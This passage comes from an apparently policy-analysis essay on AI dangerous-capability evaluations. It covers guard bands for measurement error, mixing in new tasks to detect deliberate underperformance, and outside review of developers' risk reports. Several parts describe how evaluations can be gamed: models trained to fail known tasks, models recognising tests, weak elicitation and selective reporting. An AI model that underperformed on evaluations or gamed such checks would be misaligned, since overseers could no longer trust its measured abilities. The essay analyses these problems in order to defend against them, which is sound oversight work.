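Each extra step also needs its own evidence, and current tests can barely separate two levels. Schuett and colleagues found that experts were uncertain how many tiers there should be. Designers who make every step small enough to be harmless to the developer may also introduce safeguards too slowly to protect anyone.

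### A guard band

A guard band is a margin for measurement error, so a model passes only if testers show that it is clearly below the threshold. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the threshold is a true success rate of 50%, and a model scores 46%. An approximate upper bound for its true rate is s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. The 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound, which is too low only about one time in 20. Here the bound is about 54%, so the model does not pass.

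Here the upper bound is 0.46 + 1.645 × 0.050, or about 54%, which is above 50%, so the model fails. A score of 41% has an upper bound of about 49% and passes. With 400 tasks the uncertainty is half as large, so a score of 45% passes.

| Number of tasks | Highest score that passes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 45% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 24% | 4% |
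| 400 | 45.75% | 64% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 47.9% | 99% | 5% |

Without a guard band, a model exactly at the threshold has a 46% chance of passing the 100-task test by scoring below 50%. With one, the chance is only 4%. The band also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. A model whose true success rate is 45% will probably fail a short test and almost certainly pass a long one. Under a plain cutoff, by contrast, a dangerous model has its best chance of passing when the test is short and noisy.

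The developer can exploit this by adding near-copies of existing tasks. If a 400-task test is 100 tasks in four slightly different versions, and a model does equally well on all versions of each task, the extra 300 results add no information. The formula would pass a score of 45%, but the true upper bound is about 53%. Someone other than the developer therefore has to judge how different the tasks are. The developer can also run the test several times and report only the lowest score. With five runs of the 100-task test, a model at the threshold passes about 20% of the time instead of 4%.

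A guard band is itself a new cutoff, so a developer whose model scores 43% has a reason to lower the score by two points, but the resulting errors are less serious. A model that would score 44% without manipulation, and reaches 41% with it, is probably still below the 50% threshold. A model at the threshold would have to drop about nine points to pass falsely. The same reasoning justified setting an exam's cutoff at 94 when the real standard was 90.

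A nine-point margin gives little protection against weak elicitation. In experiments by Buchanan and colleagues, changing the harness alone moved one model's score by 20 points, so a model capable of 60% might score 40% and pass. The margin should therefore also allow for the points a determined user could add. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points, and attackers could use four times as many tokens as the testers, the testers should add 10 points to the score before applying the band. The highest passing score on the 100-task test then falls from 41% to 31%.

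Anthropic's policy once had a margin of this kind and a rule that counted doubt against the company, but Anthropic has since dropped both.

Early-warning thresholds such as Google DeepMind's allow for a different kind of uncertainty, about how soon a dangerous ability will follow a warning sign. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict the size of this gap, or even be sure that there is one. The two abilities may have a common cause and appear together, or a model may acquire the dangerous one first. A guard band for measurement error is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on such a forecast.

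### New and unseen tasks

Small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side did much worse when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashed them on the passenger's side. Testing an AI model on new tasks can similarly show whether its result holds beyond the test its developer expected.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the worry is that a score will understate what the model can do. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to refuse them or answer them badly while the model keeps most of the underlying ability. Developers may also do this unintentionally. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour.

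Testers can check whether a model is underperforming on familiar tasks by mixing them with new ones of similar difficulty. Suppose a model solves 30% of 200 familiar tasks and 45% of 200 new ones. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 5 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is strong evidence that the model's performance on the familiar tasks understates its ability.

But the new tasks may be easier. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluations need repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. A test that keeps changing is hard to repeat. Exam boards have the same problem, and they cannot test last year's pupils on the new paper with their knowledge unchanged. AI testers can run last year's model on this year's tasks and measure directly how much the difficulty has changed, provided the developer keeps the old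 model available and the testers use the same budget and tools.

Realistic tasks in biology or cybersecurity are expensive to write, and once a task has run on the developer's computers, it no longer counts as unseen. Models may also recognise a new test as a test. Developers still design many of their own dangerous-capability evaluations, so they already know the tasks in them, even when those tasks are new to the model.

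### Replacing the line with an argument

A developer can also replace the pass mark with a written argument, as Anthropic largely does in its risk reports. An argument can cover things that no test measures well, such as whether a model's most skilled users could do more with it next month. The developer also has no exact number to aim at.

A developer can instead game the argument by choosing which dangers to discuss, how to word a doubtful finding, and what to call "low". Cotra considers companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove.

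A numerical limit on risk would not solve this. Aviation has such limits. In the United States, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues expect a limit fixed in advance to stop companies from talking themselves into accepting more danger. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a strict limit would give companies a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

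Outside reviewers can catch bad arguments, as METR did with the staff survey in Anthropic's February report. METR could still judge whether the conclusion was right because it had its own evidence, including its time horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 and several earlier Claude models. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find its flaws but may not be able to tell whether the conclusion is right.

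METR (2026) published two versions of that review, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It advised readers to use the first. This leaves a record of any weak passages that a developer fixes after criticism. METR also asked for larger surveys with more precise answer options, and for evidence that shows progress earlier. Anthropic's private August report included leading indicators, so the advice may have had some effect.

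Barnett and Thiergart would make such reviews much stricter. They want regulators to require a published list of the assumptions behind each evaluation, with a justification for each one. One such assumption is that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Outside experts would assess the list, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Doubt would then count against the developer, as it does with a guard band. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so the rule, applied literally, might halt most work on advanced models. Its supporters may welcome that, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

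### Combining the designs

| Design | Weak elicitation | Selective reporting | Lenient judgement | Moving the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scorers | Stops it if they run the tests with enough time and money | Stops it if they see every run | Reduces it, more so at a distance | No effect |
| Equal re-checking | Stops it only if the second test is stronger | Stops one-sided retakes | Reduces it | No effect |
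| Hidden or random cutoff | Makes small reductions less useful | Makes small reductions less useful | Stops precise help at the line | Stops it if an outsider sets the range and makes the draw |
| Published score and uncertainty | Exposes it if the budget and tools are included | Exposes it if all runs are included | Exposes near misses | Lets readers apply the old line |
| Small steps | Weakens the motive | Weakens the motive | Weakens the motive | Weakens the motive |
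| Guard band | Covers only small effects | Reduces it | Makes doubt count against the developer | No effect |
| New tasks | Exposes training to fail known tasks | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Risk report with outside review | Exposes it if assumptions are stated | Depends on the reviewers' access | Can increase it | Exposes it if reviewers compare versions |

The best-supported combination is outside scoring with equal re-checking, and New York's exams provide good evidence for both. Outside scoring removes much of the personal motive to help, and equal re-checking keeps results on one side of the cutoff from getting more second chances than those on the other. A guard band is supported more by arithmetic than by experience, but it belongs with these two because it settles close results without relying on anyone's goodwill. It is dangerous on its own because a developer that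 controls elicitation can push a score through the band, and the result will then look more rigorous than a plain pass.

An outside verdict is also much more useful if the evaluators can publish the score, the testing conditions and every run. METR had good access in its work at Anthropic, but publication was limited. Currently, the company that benefits from a redaction also decides on it. Where full publication would be dangerous, a second outside body could read the unredacted evidence and decide which redactions are necessary.

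Risk reports work best as an addition to these measures, for dangers that tests can't yet score. Without tests, a report relies more on the developer's judgement, and judgement was the weak point in restaurant inspections and school grading. Random audits work well with any of these designs and cost less than re-testing every model. The case for random cutoffs is much weaker, because there are few models and one unlucky draw could matter a lot.

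Even with these designs, a developer can rewrite the threshold unless someone else has to approve the change. Schuett and colleagues found experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still set their own.
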